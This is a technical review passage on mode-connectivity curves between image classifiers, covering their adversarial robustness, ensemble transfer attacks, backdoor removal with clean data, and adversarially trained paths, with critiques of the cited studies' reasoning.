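Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the robustness of networks along such curves. They joined pairs of VGG networks on CIFAR-10 in which neither, one or both networks had been adversarially trained. They fitted each curve to the clean loss over the whole training set, then took nine evenly spaced networks from it and attacked each one separately with ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

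The clean loss showed no barrier on any of the curves, but the adversarial loss rose between the endpoints on all of them, most visibly where at least one endpoint was adversarially trained. When both endpoints were adversarially trained, the networks along the curve were less robust than either endpoint, although their clean losses were similar.

This may be because the formula for the curve gives θ a large share in the middle, and θ was adjusted over 100 passes of training on clean images alone. At t = 0.5, each of the network's weights is the sum of half its value in θ and a quarter of its value at each end. Even at t = 0.1, θ contributes 18%. Ordinary training doesn't favor robust features over fragile ones that lower the clean loss just as well, so the middle of the curve can lose the robust features that the ends gained from adversarial training.

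Croce and colleagues' model soups support this explanation. They involved no clean training and kept much of the robustness of the models they combined, though those models' shared starting point probably helped too.

A rise in the adversarial loss is less informative for two ordinary networks, because their accuracy at 8/255 is already close to zero and the loss can keep growing as a network becomes more confident in its mistakes.

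### Curvature or slope?

Zhao and colleagues found that the adversarial loss along the paths closely followed the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. They also offered a proof of the connection, in which they assume that the clean loss is constant along the path and conclude that the length of the input gradient must be constant too, so any change in the adversarial loss must come from curvature.

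That conclusion requires the loss to be constant at every input near the image, but then the loss on the altered images would also be constant and there would be no barrier. If the loss is constant only on the data, the input gradient can change. In the two-weight network with the logistic loss, raising w₂ from 0 to 4 does not change the clean loss but multiplies the length of the input gradient by 4.1 and the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian by 17. We would therefore expect a strong correlation with curvature even if the larger gradient caused most of the barrier.

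### Averaging networks along a curve

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment much like Raghavan and Thomson's. They joined two ordinary VGG networks with a curve trained on clean images, randomly chose networks along it and averaged their outputs. The attacker computed adversarial examples on one of the two original networks and knew nothing about the curve. Averaging reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 79%, and the results were similar with a curve trained on adversarial examples.

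On the FIP ensemble, the corresponding failure rate fell from 63% to about 44%. The two studies' results could differ because of how each selected its networks or which surrogate it used. Zhao and colleagues attacked a network at one end of the curve they averaged over, so its adversarial examples probably resembled those of its neighbours. Testing both kinds of path against the same surrogate at the same radius would separate these explanations.

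### Repairing a backdoored network

The same curves worked much better against backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor during training by adding a small trigger pattern to some of the images and changing their labels. The trained network then behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve between two backdoored VGG networks using only clean images.

With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 had 88% clean accuracy, the same as an untampered network, and the trigger worked only 1.1% of the time, compared with at least 98% at the two ends of the path. Adding random noise to the weights instead did not work. The better of two noisy networks had 24% clean accuracy, and the trigger still worked 91% of the time.

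This success doesn't carry over to adversarial examples, because the two weaknesses have different origins. The backdoor comes from mislabelled images, so training on clean ones doesn't reinforce it. But training on clean images is what makes an ordinary network vulnerable to small perturbations. A path fitted to clean images can therefore remove the backdoor and still produce networks that are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

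### Paths that keep the adversarial loss low

The barriers belong to particular curves, and other curves may avoid them. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial training along the path:

minimise over θ the average over t of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; φ(t)) ].

Each training step uses PGD to attack the network at a random point t on the path, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The barrier disappeared between two adversarially trained networks and between two ordinary ones, but remained between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. The researchers took this as a sign that no path without a barrier joins those two.

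A curve with a single bend can't establish that. If adversarial training starts from the ordinary network's weights and lowers the adversarial loss steadily, the weights trace a path from the ordinary network to a robust one. An adversarially trained curve might then join this new robust network to the other robust network without a barrier, as it did for the pair in the study. The combined path could avoid the rise, though it would need more bends than the curve Zhao and colleagues used.

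The order of the hidden units also matters. Two networks may contain units that do nearly the same job but sit in different positions, so a path between the networks has to turn each unit into an unrelated one. *Optimizing mode connectivity via neuron alignment* proposes reordering one network's units so that their activations match the other's before fitting the curve. Reordering doesn't change either network's robustness, but it greatly reduced the barrier between two adversarially trained networks. Part of the original barrier therefore depended on which of many equivalent sets of weights the path connected.

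*Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) reports that an ordinary curve between a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one trained against ℓ2 attacks did not pass through networks highly robust to both. The paper proposes fitting the curve to lower the loss under attacks in different norms.

### Choosing a path by clean performance

Clean loss and clean outputs are poor criteria for choosing a robust network, even among networks close to one that is already robust. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* reached a similar result by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained transformation, a technique known as stitching. Stitching robust and ordinary networks together preserved clean accuracy. But training the transformation for clean accuracy significantly reduced robust accuracy, even when both parts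 came from robust networks. Training it on adversarial examples allowed two robust parts to keep both kinds of accuracy.

The same problem could arise when someone uses an FIP to prune an adversarially trained network or teach it a new task. Preserving the outputs on ordinary images does not ensure that the network stays robust on inputs between them. One could also require the outputs to stay the same on adversarial examples, recomputing the examples as the weights change. This would be a mistake for a network without adversarial training, because it would also preserve the network's wrong answers.
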